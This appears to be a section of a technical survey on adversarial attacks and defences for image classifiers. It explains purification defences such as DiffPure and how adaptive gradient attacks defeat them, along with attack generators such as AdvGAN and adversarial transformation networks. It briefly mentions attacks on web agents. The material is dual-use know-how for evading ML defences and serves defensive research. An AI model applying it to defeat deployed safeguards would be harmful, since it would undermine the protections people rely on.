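maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

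F is a middle layer of VGG, an image classifier that Naseer and colleagues were not trying to defend. They chose VGG because perturbations computed on its features transferred best to other networks. The attack first adds random noise, because at x′ = x the distance is zero and its gradient gives no useful direction. It then continues as PGD does.

The purifier, called NRP, learns to undo this damage with a loss of three parts:

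loss = 1 · (feature loss) + 0.01 · (pixel loss) + 0.005 · (GAN loss)

The feature loss is the mean absolute difference between the VGG features of the purified and clean images, and the pixel loss is their L2 distance. The GAN loss is −log σ(D(P(x′)) − D(x)), where σ converts a score into a probability. It depends on how far the discriminator D scores the purified image P(x′) above the clean image x, rather than on each score separately. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the clean image scores 2 points higher.

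Training didn't reach a useful result without the feature loss, but removing the pixel loss made the purifier only slightly worse. Naseer and colleagues also left out HGD's direct connection from input to output because that connection could carry the perturbation through.

NRP was tested on ImageNet in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent at ε = 16, for adversarial examples computed on several undefended networks at once. The stronger attack, DIM-TI, varies and shifts the image while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation depends less on any one network.

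| Purifier | FGSM | DIM-TI |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 38.1 | 83.4 |
| APE-GAN | 32.0 | 74.5 |
| HGD | 4.9 | 82.6 |
| NRP | 3.7 | 31.9 |

HGD almost matched NRP against FGSM but failed against DIM-TI. Neither attack took the purifier into account, so an attacker could defeat HGD without knowing about it, by using a better transfer attack than the ones in its training set.

NRP did even better against perturbations made by a generator, though these attacks weren't adaptive either. Each attack used a generator trained against Inception v3. At ε = 16, the classifier's accuracy without a purifier was 30.9% when the generator had trained on ImageNet, 56.6% for comics and 23.7% for paintings. NRP raised all three to between 94% and 96%, compared with 95.6% on clean images. It also restored most of an object detector's performance under the ImageNet-trained attack, raising mean average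 precision from 8.1 to 50.3.

In one partly adaptive test, the attacker knew NRP's training data and method, trained a local purifier with a different architecture, and ran DIM-TI through it with BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient. These examples fooled the protected classifier 16.1% or 18.8% of the time, depending on which local purifier the attacker used. The oblivious version of the attack, computed on the same ResNet, succeeded 17.8% of the time.

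The attacker gained almost nothing from knowing the defence, which suggests that the attack was weak. It took ten steps, used one local purifier and also had to transfer to a different classifier. Carlini and Wagner had used 32 local auto-encoders against MagNet. NRP is a deterministic, differentiable network like HGD, but none of these tests includes the end-to-end PGD attack that defeated HGD.

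### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model trains on clean images mixed with a known amount of random noise, and it learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start the process part of the way through. Their purifier, DiffPure, first adds noise to the input for a time t:

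xₜ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · n

where n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the hope is that it removes the perturbation too. DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model and needs no adversarial examples, labels or classifier for training.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues usually set t to 0.1, where t = 1 would be pure noise. With the standard noise schedule, a is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually work with pixels between −1 and 1, where a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes 0.06. The noise in each pixel is therefore about five times as large as the perturbation.

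Over the whole image, the perturbation can change a classifier's score more than the noise does. Take a linear classifier whose 3,072 weights all have size 1. A perturbation of 0.06 per value can change its score by 0.06 × 3,072 ≈ 180, while the noise, which mostly cancels, typically changes it by 0.32 × √3,072 ≈ 18. Adding noise doesn't hide the perturbation from such a classifier, so purification depends mostly on the denoising.

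More noise brings the adversarial and clean images closer together. Nie and colleagues prove that the gap between the two distributions never grows as t increases. But more noise also destroys image content, which the model then has to fill in. Raising t from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under BPDA from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. The best t also depended on the attack, ranging from 0.075 for L∞ perturbations to 0.15 for small spatial distortions, but a defender has to choose one value without knowing which attack is coming.

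DiffPure keeps a noisy copy of the input, so the layout survives and the model only has to fill in detail, whereas Defense-GAN has to produce the whole picture from scratch. DiffPure can therefore handle CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where Defense-GAN's approach had trouble. Unlike APE-GAN, it doesn't learn from adversarial examples. However, DiffPure is slow, and Nie and colleagues call it unsuitable for real-time use.

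### How DiffPure's accuracy fell

DiffPure's original tests were adaptive, and the results looked excellent. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable adversarially trained classifier that used no extra data. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%.

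DiffPure is hard to attack for much the same reasons as Defense-GAN. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to differentiate through many steps, and randomness. Nie and colleagues had dealt with the memory problem using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

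Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler attack that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, making the process short enough to differentiate directly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then computed the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. Both groups used PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each of the 200 attack steps. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

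| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | BPDA with EOT | 81.4 | Nie and colleagues |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.4 | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.6 | Nie and colleagues |
| Fewer steps | AutoAttack | 63.6 | Lee and Kim |
| Fewer steps | PGD with EOT | 46.8 | Lee and Kim |
| Full gradient | PGD with EOT | 45.8 | Li and colleagues |

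The classifiers may differ between rows, so small differences mean little, but the drop from about 70% to 46% is far too large to explain that way. Doubling the number of steps or EOT samples didn't lower the last figure any further. Other purifiers' accuracy fell more when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with better gradients. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, went from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, went from 47.2% to 0%.

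BPDA's identity shortcut, which treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the shortcut suits blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially.

Recent work has only partly applied this lesson. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that PGD with EOT tests them better, yet it uses AutoAttack with full gradients to keep its results comparable with adversarial training. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents as an advantage a preprocessing step that blocks the attacker's access to gradients. This is another case of gradient obfuscation, which *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression-based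 purifiers, warns is not genuine robustness.

### Randomness and repeated attempts

DiffPure's accuracy under attack may owe more to random noise than to cleaning. Nie and colleagues found that a version with deterministic denoising kept 39.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.6% for the random version, and took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. But under Li and colleagues' full-gradient attack, a deterministic sampler kept 41.2% and the random one 45.8%. The gap shrank from about 31 points to less than five, which suggests that much of the original benefit of randomness came from disrupting the attack.

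*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this more directly by giving the attacker the random numbers as well as the weights. It concludes that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade the attack's direction and cannot remove the perturbation itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly finds that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response and more often smooths or redirects it.

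Because purification is random, an attacker can also keep trying, as with MagNet's randomly chosen auto-encoders. If an adversarial example fools the classifier after one purification in five, a test with a single attempt per image gives the defence 80% accuracy, but an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once 89% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise single-attempt tests for this reason in *DiffHammer*. They also argue that averaging gradients over all random purifications can produce a poor compromise, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

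Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, make the strongest claim against diffusion purifiers. They attribute the high reported accuracies to inaccurate gradients and to tests with a single random purification, and say the defence "collapses" once an evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission. They argue theoretically that a gradient attack mainly steers the diffusion model, so that its output is itself adversarial. If so, the model's ability to generate realistic images does not protect against the attack.

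They also designed an attack that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes across the image and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep them hard to notice. These changes are hard for denoisers to remove because they resemble natural variation in a photograph. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 EOT samples and measured 0.0% accuracy for both a version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in one step. The attack has no fixed L∞ or L2 budget, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 45.8% at 8/255. *TARO* reports that its own purifier stays substantially more robust, but papers introducing new purifiers have often reported good results for them.

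Simpler purifiers also work less well when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested web agents, AI systems that operate websites, on 60 shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did.

### Purification compared with adversarial training

Li and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. All the defences below protect CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same architecture and are tested against adaptive attacks. The adversarially trained classifier learned from L∞ examples and about 50 million generated images. ADBM, Li and colleagues' own purifier, is a diffusion model retrained to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. Its training also used L∞ examples, computed through the purifier and classifier together. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

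| Defence | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

Adversarial training does far better than purification against the attack it was trained on, which reverses the original claim for DiffPure, but far worse on the two norms it hadn't seen. A defender should therefore prefer adversarial training when sure of the attacker's budget, and otherwise has reason to consider a diffusion purifier. The comparison used AutoAttack on the trained classifier and PGD with EOT on the purifiers, because each is the stronger test for that kind of defence. It didn't include the low-frequency attack.

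Purifiers also did well when the attacker could only query the system or transfer examples from an undefended model. On SVHN at 8/255, DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy over four such attacks and ADBM averaged 93.2%, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Speed may be less of an obstacle than it first seemed, since ADBM lost only about two points of L∞ accuracy when it denoised in one step instead of five.

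No GAN-based purifier seems to have a comparable result under full gradients. The closest evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who used StyleGAN2, a much better generator than Defense-GAN's, to purify photographs of faces before a classifier checked for glasses. Under BPDA with EOT and an L∞ budget of 16/255, accuracy was 10.8% when purification searched the generator's range, 26.4% when the search started from an encoder's guess, and 75.0% with the encoder alone. DiffPure kept about 90%.

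The 75.0% is the best of these results for a GAN, but it was measured on binary classification under a weak attack. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4% under BPDA to 45.8% under an attack with better gradients, and such an attack could lower the 75.0% too.

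## AdvGAN: training a generator to attack a classifier

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack solve a new optimisation problem for every image. In 2017 researchers began training generators that could instead turn any image into an adversarial example in a single forward pass. Like APE-GAN, AdvGAN has an image-to-image generator and a discriminator, but its generator is trained to produce images that a classifier mislabels. AdvGAN made undefended classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 output the attacker's chosen label 94.7% to 99.3% of the time. Its success rate against adversarially trained classifiers was mostly between 6% and 30%.

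### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained attack generators without a discriminator. An adversarial transformation network (ATN) takes an image x and outputs an image x′ that the target model f should assign to a chosen class t. The target model's weights stay fixed, but gradients pass back through it to the ATN, which minimises

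loss = β · ‖x′ − x‖₂ + ‖f(x′) − r(f(x), t)‖₂

Here f(x) is the target model's list of class probabilities for the original image, and r makes t the most likely class by setting its probability to 1.5 times the largest in the list, then rescaling the list to add up to 1. Suppose the target model gives a digit probabilities of 0.7 for a 3, 0.2 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 7, and the attacker wants a 7. The 0.1 becomes 1.05, and rescaling gives 0.36 for the 3, 0.10 for the 8 and 0.54 for the 7, so the 3 still ranks above the 8. Baluja and Fischer kept the order of the other classes because they expected this to need smaller changes to the image than requiring a probability of 1 for the 7. The method needs no labels, since the target model supplies f(x).

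Each ATN is trained for one target class, so the MNIST experiments needed ten. The weight β controls how much the ATN may alter the image. As β fell from 0.010 to 0.005 to 0.001, one architecture's success rate rose from 66.6% to 82.5% to 91.4%, but the digits became less faithful to the originals. The loss doesn't cap the perturbation, so these rates aren't comparable with those of an attack limited to ε = 0.3.

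An attacker with an average success rate of 82.5% can't necessarily choose any label for 82.5% of images. When Baluja and Fischer gave 1,000 digits to all ten ATNs, only 283 were vulnerable to every one.

The ATNs worked poorly on classifiers they weren't trained to fool. One that fooled its own target 82.5% of the time fooled four other MNIST classifiers between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time. The rate was only 15.7% on a classifier that differed from the target only in its random starting weights. Training an ATN against three classifiers at once raised its success on the two left out of training, from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other.

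On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception-ResNet v2 with four target classes. ATNs that rebuilt the whole image succeeded between 56.6% and 92.1% of the time, depending on the architecture and the class. ATNs that added a perturbation to the image were less reliable. Two such architectures succeeded between 43.2% and 85.6% of the time for binoculars, soccer balls and zebras, but 0.2% and 0.0% of the time for volcanoes, even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on that class. These ATNs added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, which is close to a universal perturbation.

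### AdvGAN's three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, developed AdvGAN independently of ATNs. The generator outputs a perturbation G(x), and the adversarial example x + G(x) then goes to two networks. The discriminator D judges whether it looks like a real image, and the target model f classifies it. The generator minimises

loss = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

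where α and β are weights and the terms, averaged over the training images, are:

- L_adv = ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t), the target model's loss for the attacker's chosen class t. It falls as the model's output moves towards t.
- L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), the usual GAN value function, with the adversarial example in place of a generated image.
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), a penalty on any perturbation whose L2 length exceeds c.

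In the experiments, L_adv was the misclassification term of the CW attack with κ = 0. Xiao and colleagues also replaced the logarithms in L_GAN with squared errors, which made training more stable.

On the four-pixel image with c = 0.3, a perturbation of 0.25 in every pixel has an L2 length of 0.5, so the hinge adds a penalty of 0.2. A perturbation of 0.1 in every pixel has a length of 0.2, so the penalty is zero. A plain L2 penalty would be 0.5 and 0.2 for these perturbations, and would reach zero only when the perturbation disappeared. It would therefore work against the attack even when the perturbation was already small enough, whereas the hinge lets the generator use any perturbation up to length 0.3 without penalty.

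The hinge is a soft limit, because the generator can exceed c if doing so lowers L_adv enough. It also uses the L2 norm, while the experiments limited the L∞ norm to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Staying within those limits takes another step, such as clipping each pixel of G(x), but Xiao and colleagues don't describe one.

During training, the target model classifies each adversarial example, and the resulting gradient updates the generator while the target model's weights stay fixed. After training, the attacker can create adversarial examples with the generator alone, without access to the target model, which makes this a semi-whitebox attack.

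The class t appears in the loss, but the generator's only input is x. So as the formulas are written, an attacker who wants to choose among ten labels has to train ten generators, as with ATNs.

### Success on undefended classifiers

AdvGAN's targeted attacks succeeded on 97.9%, 97.1% and 98.3% of images for Xiao and colleagues' MNIST classifiers A, B and C. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 94.7% for a ResNet and 99.3% for a Wide ResNet. These are strong results for one forward pass, though attacks that optimise each image separately fail less often. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had no fixed perturbation budget, succeeded on every image in their tests of APE-GAN and the classifiers it defends.

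AdvGAN's attack on Inception v3 succeeded on all 100 ImageNet-style photographs tested. Each photograph had a random wrong class as its target, and the L∞ budget was 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues then showed people each of these adversarial images next to its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Fifty workers made 500 choices and picked the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The perturbations were evidently hard to see, but their budget was only 0.01, which allows a change of less than three levels on the scale of 0 to 255 and is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Other attacks might have done as well with the same budget, but the study didn't include any. The PGD examples that workers easily spotted in Song and colleagues' experiments had a budget of 0.31.

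### What the discriminator contributes

Xiao and colleagues retrained the MNIST generator with simpler losses and kept the budget at 0.3.

| Loss | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| L_adv and a plain L2 penalty, similar to an ATN | 86.2 |
| L_adv and the hinge | 91.1 |
| L_adv, the hinge and the discriminator | 98.3 |

The hinge result fits the four-pixel example, since the plain penalty shrinks perturbations that are already within the budget. The discriminator's contribution is more surprising, because it is meant to make images realistic, and an extra requirement can't strengthen the best possible attack within a fixed budget. The discriminator may have made training easier or helped the generator work on new images. The weights of the terms may also have suited the full loss better. Xiao and colleagues report neither the weights nor repeated training runs, so the experiment can't distinguish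 between these explanations.

Later evidence on whether the discriminator helps is mixed. Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, adapted AdvGAN++, a revised AdvGAN, to disguise photographs of faces from a recognition system. At the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded 98% of the time both with and without a discriminator. They conclude that the discriminator is unnecessary when the perturbation is meant to be invisible. At larger limits, however, image quality fell quickly without it.

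Merrigan and Smeaton also found that their discriminator gave every image a probability of about 0.5, altered or not, and inferred that it wasn't helping the generator avoid detection. That is reasonable, but a discriminator also outputs 0.5 at the ideal end point of GAN training, when it has already helped the generator improve as much as it can. The one difference in the discriminator's favour appeared after they blurred the images, a simple defence. The attack trained with a discriminator still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 59% for the one trained without it. Each figure seems to come from a single trained model, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

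### Adversarially trained classifiers

Xiao and colleagues expected AdvGAN to succeed against defences more often than other attacks, because its discriminator pushes the adversarial examples towards the distribution of real images. They tested this on three kinds of adversarial training. The first used FGSM examples, the second used the iterative method of Mądry and colleagues, and the third, ensemble adversarial training, used FGSM examples from the classifier itself and from two other networks. Each cell below gives the percentage success rates of FGSM, the CW attack and AdvGAN, in that order.

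| Classifier | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 4.3 / 4.6 / 8.0 | 1.6 / 4.2 / 6.3 | 4.4 / 3.0 / 5.6 |
| MNIST, B | 6.0 / 4.5 / 7.2 | 2.7 / 3.2 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 3.0 / 6.6 |
| MNIST, C | 2.7 / 3.0 / 18.7 | 1.6 / 2.2 / 13.5 | 1.6 / 1.9 / 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 13.1 / 11.9 / 16.0 | 10.0 / 10.3 / 14.3 | 22.8 / 21.4 / 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 5.0 / 7.6 / 14.3 | 4.7 / 8.4 / 13.9 | 14.9 / 13.9 / 20.8 |

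AdvGAN has the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cells. The exception is the iteratively trained version of model B, where FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. But all the rates are low. AdvGAN fooled one classifier 97.9% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterward.

Xiao and colleagues computed every adversarial example on the original classifier, without accounting for the defence, and then tested it on the adversarially trained version. They call the setting semi-whitebox, but the attacker had access only to the undefended network, so the table measures transfer from one network to another. This put the CW attack at a particular disadvantage, because examples with κ = 0 transfer poorly.

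Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may be ordinary classification errors. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the defended classifiers mislabelled clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of clean images and 14.4% of FGSM examples made using a surrogate trained on clean images. If the success rates here count every error, FGSM's 14.9% on the iteratively trained Wide ResNet could be mostly ordinary errors. AdvGAN would then have caused perhaps eight percentage points of its 20.8%, although the two networks' clean error rates may well differ.

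### The MNIST challenge

Xiao and colleagues also trained AdvGAN directly against an adversarially trained MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues had released the network as part of *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The network kept 88.93% accuracy under attack, so it was wrong on about 11% of images, including any it would have mislabelled anyway.

On the same network, accuracy was 95.23% under FGSM, 93.66% under PGD and 91.69% under the CW attack. AdvGAN was therefore the strongest attack in the comparison, though Mądry and colleagues had already reduced their own MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3% with a longer PGD attack.

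The contest used a second network with secret weights, and entrants had to submit images that would transfer to it. AdvGAN took first place in September 2017 by reducing that network's accuracy to 92.76%. The runner-up, which ran PGD against three adversarially trained copies, had reduced it to 93.54%, a difference of 78 images out of 10,000. AdvGAN was still first when black-box submissions closed in October 2017, and the final table lists only four attacks besides the organisers' own.

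After the contest, the organisers released the secret weights and opened a white-box leaderboard, which accepted entries until May 2022. The best attack listed, from August 2021, leaves the network with 88.00% accuracy. AdvGAN isn't listed because its 88.93% came from the other network. If the two networks were equally robust, twelve of the listed attacks would rank above AdvGAN, and PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, at 89.62%, would rank just below it. Those twelve attacks improved on AdvGAN's result by less than one percentage point in almost four years, so there may be little room for stronger attacks within that budget.

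### Attacking through a surrogate

Training AdvGAN requires gradients from the target model. For a black-box attack, Xiao and colleagues train a surrogate on the target's outputs and use its gradients instead. Hu and Tan had already used a GAN, called MalGAN, to disguise malware from black-box detectors in 2017.

In the simpler version, static distillation, the attacker trains the surrogate once. The attacker sends a set of ordinary images to the target model b and trains the surrogate f to match b's outputs by minimising the cross-entropy H(f(x), b(x)). Xiao and colleagues used images that were not in the target's training data. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against f as if it were the target.

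Static distillation trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs on ordinary images, but the generator is trained to produce images that the surrogate misclassifies. Suppose the generator turns a 3 into an image that the surrogate classifies as a 5 with probability 0.8, while the target still classifies it as a 3 with probability 0.9. The generator has exploited a weakness in the surrogate that the target doesn't have, and nothing in the generator's training will correct this.

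Dynamic distillation corrects it by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the surrogate fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Hold the generator fixed, send its adversarial examples to the target, and train the surrogate on the answers together with those for the original images.

In the example, if 3 and 5 are the only possible labels, the surrogate's cross-entropy on the altered image is −0.9 · ln 0.2 − 0.1 · ln 0.8 ≈ 1.47. Matching the target's output would lower it to 0.33, so the second step trains the surrogate to classify the image as a 3. The generator then has to find a different perturbation, and the perturbations that still work after many rounds are those that also fool the target.

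The attack success rates in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* show how much the second step matters. They are percentages, measured on undefended classifiers.

| Target model | Semi-whitebox | Black-box, static | Black-box, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 97.9 | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, B | 97.1 | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, C | 98.3 | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 94.7 | 10.3 | 78.5 |
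| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.3 | 13.3 | 81.8 |

Dynamic distillation raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4% on model A and from 10.3% to 78.5% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The gain on model C was less than seven percentage points because static distillation already reached 87.3%. The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, as if the attacker had correctly guessed the target's design. Models A and B are the better test of an attack on an unknown network, and the static surrogate did much worse on them.

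The black-box attack still depends on transfer, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as not doing so. The generator learns from the surrogate's gradients, and its examples must then work on another model. Dynamic distillation improves that transfer by training the surrogate to match the target on the adversarial examples the generator produces.

This attack requires many queries because every round produces new adversarial examples that the target has to label. An attacker with 10,000 images who runs 50 rounds would need half a million labels for the adversarial examples alone. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries they made. A service that limits or monitors queries could make the attack impractical.

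They also tested the black-box attack on adversarially trained versions of model B. AdvGAN succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.5% for FGSM and CW examples. But the comparison favoured AdvGAN, because its surrogate was trained on model B's outputs, while the FGSM and CW examples were generated from model A without querying model B.

The black-box rates are also higher than the semi-whitebox rates for the same three defences, which were between 5.8% and 7.2%. The black-box attack could do better despite having less information because neither version was trained against the defence, and examples computed on a surrogate with a different architecture happened to transfer better to the defended network than examples computed on the original model B. An attacker with real white-box access would have trained the generator on the defended network.

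### AdvGAN++ and its features

Researchers have revised AdvGAN several times. GE-AdvGAN is designed to attack unseen models, CycleAdvGAN trains an attack and a defence together, and *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) adds progressive auto-regression. In an earlier revision, *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the generator's input image with a random vector and the output of the target model's last convolutional layer. They reasoned that a classifier's internal features are easier to disturb than an image's pixels. The generator outputs a complete adversarial image instead of a perturbation to add to the original.

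The loss again has three terms. The discriminator's term is unchanged. The attack term is the probability the target model assigns to the correct class, so the attack is untargeted. The last term is the L2 distance between the original and adversarial images, without a hinge.

Mangla and colleagues report that their attack on undefended classifiers has success rates of 98.4% for MNIST model C, 97.2% for a ResNet and 99.92% for a Wide ResNet, compared with 97.9%, 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN. The 97.9% seems to be a mistake, since Xiao and colleagues reported that figure for model A and 98.3% for model C. Using 98.3%, the gain over AdvGAN on MNIST is 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.5.

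The gains against adversarially trained classifiers are larger. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for AdvGAN and then for AdvGAN++. As in the AdvGAN tests, the attacker computed the examples on the undefended classifier.

| Classifier | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C | 18.7 → 20.0 | 13.5 → 28.0 | 12.6 → 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0 → 29.4 | 14.3 → 34.7 | 29.5 → 32.3 |
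| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.3 → 26.1 | 13.9 → 23.5 | 20.8 → 43.2 |

Mangla and colleagues swap the labels on AdvGAN's ensemble and iterative results, and the table above restores the original ones. AdvGAN++ has a higher rate than AdvGAN in every cell with either labeling.

These improvements don't show that features are a better input than pixels. AdvGAN had to make the classifier output one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success for AdvGAN++. AdvGAN also kept its perturbations within L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 8/255, but Mangla and colleagues never give the value of their limit. Larger perturbations alone could explain the higher success rates.

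Baluja and Fischer had tried a similar idea in 2017. They gave their ATNs the activations of one of the target model's last layers in addition to the image and changed nothing else. Across nine settings, success rates changed by between −2.7 and +6.3 percentage points, falling in four. That comparison is cleaner, although it used a different layer and the ATNs still received the image.

How well attacks transferred between undefended models depended heavily on the pair of models. AdvGAN++ examples computed on the Wide ResNet fooled the ResNet 89.4% of the time, and 48.2% in the other direction. The rate from MNIST model C to model B was only 20.2%.

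The new input also means that AdvGAN++, unlike AdvGAN, still needs the target model after training, because the attacker has to run each new image through almost the whole model to get its features. Merrigan and Smeaton's version for faces had 22 million parameters, including the recognition system's own layers. They trained a network with 2 million parameters to imitate it, and both had a 98% success rate.

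### Training cost and per-image attacks

Xiao and colleagues timed how long different attacks took to produce 1,000 adversarial examples. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, FGSM 0.06 seconds and the CW attack more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how long training took.

The comparison omits PGD, the attack most people would use instead. Each PGD step takes about as long as FGSM, so 40 steps for 1,000 images should take roughly 2.4 seconds on the same hardware. Once trained, AdvGAN is still hundreds of times faster, but it saves only about two seconds per 1,000 images, which matters to few attackers.

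Counting gradient computations through the target model gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the hardware. Training a generator takes one gradient computation per image in each pass through the data, while PGD takes one per image at each step. A single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images therefore takes about as many as running 40-step PGD on 1,500 images. If training took 50 passes, the generator would save computation only after attacking 75,000 images. Including the computation needed to run and update the generator and discriminator would raise that figure.

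For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained each ATN for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, which took 128,000 gradient computations. Running 40-step PGD on 3,200 images takes the same number. But each ATN produces only one wrong label, so an attacker who wanted to target all 1,000 classes would have to train 1,000 ATNs. According to Merrigan and Smeaton, the later AI-GAN avoids this by giving the generator the target class as an input.

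A generator makes up for its training time much sooner when it replaces a slow attack. Merrigan and Smeaton compared theirs with Fawkes, a program that disguises faces by optimising each photograph separately. Fawkes took 8.0 seconds per image and the generator took 0.025 seconds, after training that took 20 minutes per pass. Each pass therefore takes as long as disguising about 150 photographs with Fawkes. Merrigan and Smeaton don't say how many passes they needed, but with ten, the generator would save time overall after about 1,500 photographs.

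However, the generators that beat Fawkes's 74% success rate against the recognition system they had trained on also changed the faces much more visibly. A generator with a very strict limit on pixel changes succeeded only 65% of the time. Against a recognition system that neither method had used, Fawkes succeeded 97% of the time and that generator 55%.

A generator is most useful to someone who has to alter many images quickly or who will lose access to the target model. Merrigan and Smeaton had the first case in mind, with a network small enough to run on a phone and disguise photographs before their owner posts them. Per-image optimisation is better for measuring how robust a classifier is, because a generator may fail on an image only because the generator is imperfect. A new generator also has to be trained whenever the target changes. AdvGAN's success rate on model A fell from 97.9%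 to between 5.6% and 8.0% when the defender retrained the classifier on adversarial examples. A PGD attacker with access to the new weights could attack the retrained classifier at once.

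## Generators of universal perturbations

ATNs and AdvGAN compute a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most images, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that such perturbations exist for ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm took one image at a time, found the smallest extra change that would flip its label, added that to a running total, and shrank the total whenever it exceeded the size limit.

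In December 2017, three groups posted papers within four days of each other on generators that turn random noise into universal perturbations. These perturbations changed the predicted labels of roughly 78% to 96% of ImageNet images while altering each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Methods that adjust the perturbation directly, without a generator, have since done better.

### One change for every image

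The generator G takes random noise z and outputs a perturbation δ = G(z) of the same size as an image. During training, the attacker adds δ to many images, runs them through the target model f, and updates the generator to reduce

average over x and z of ℓ( f(x + G(z)), c )

Here c is the label that f gives the clean image x, and the loss ℓ falls as the model's output moves away from c. The target model's weights stay fixed. Unlike an AdvGAN generator, which can fit its perturbation to each image, this generator never receives an image, so it can lower the average loss only by finding a pattern that works on many images.

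A linear classifier shows why such patterns can exist. In the four-pixel example, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) lowers the score of any image by 0.5, because the change in a weighted sum depends only on the weights and the perturbation. Deep networks are not linear, but some perturbation directions evidently harm their predictions across images.

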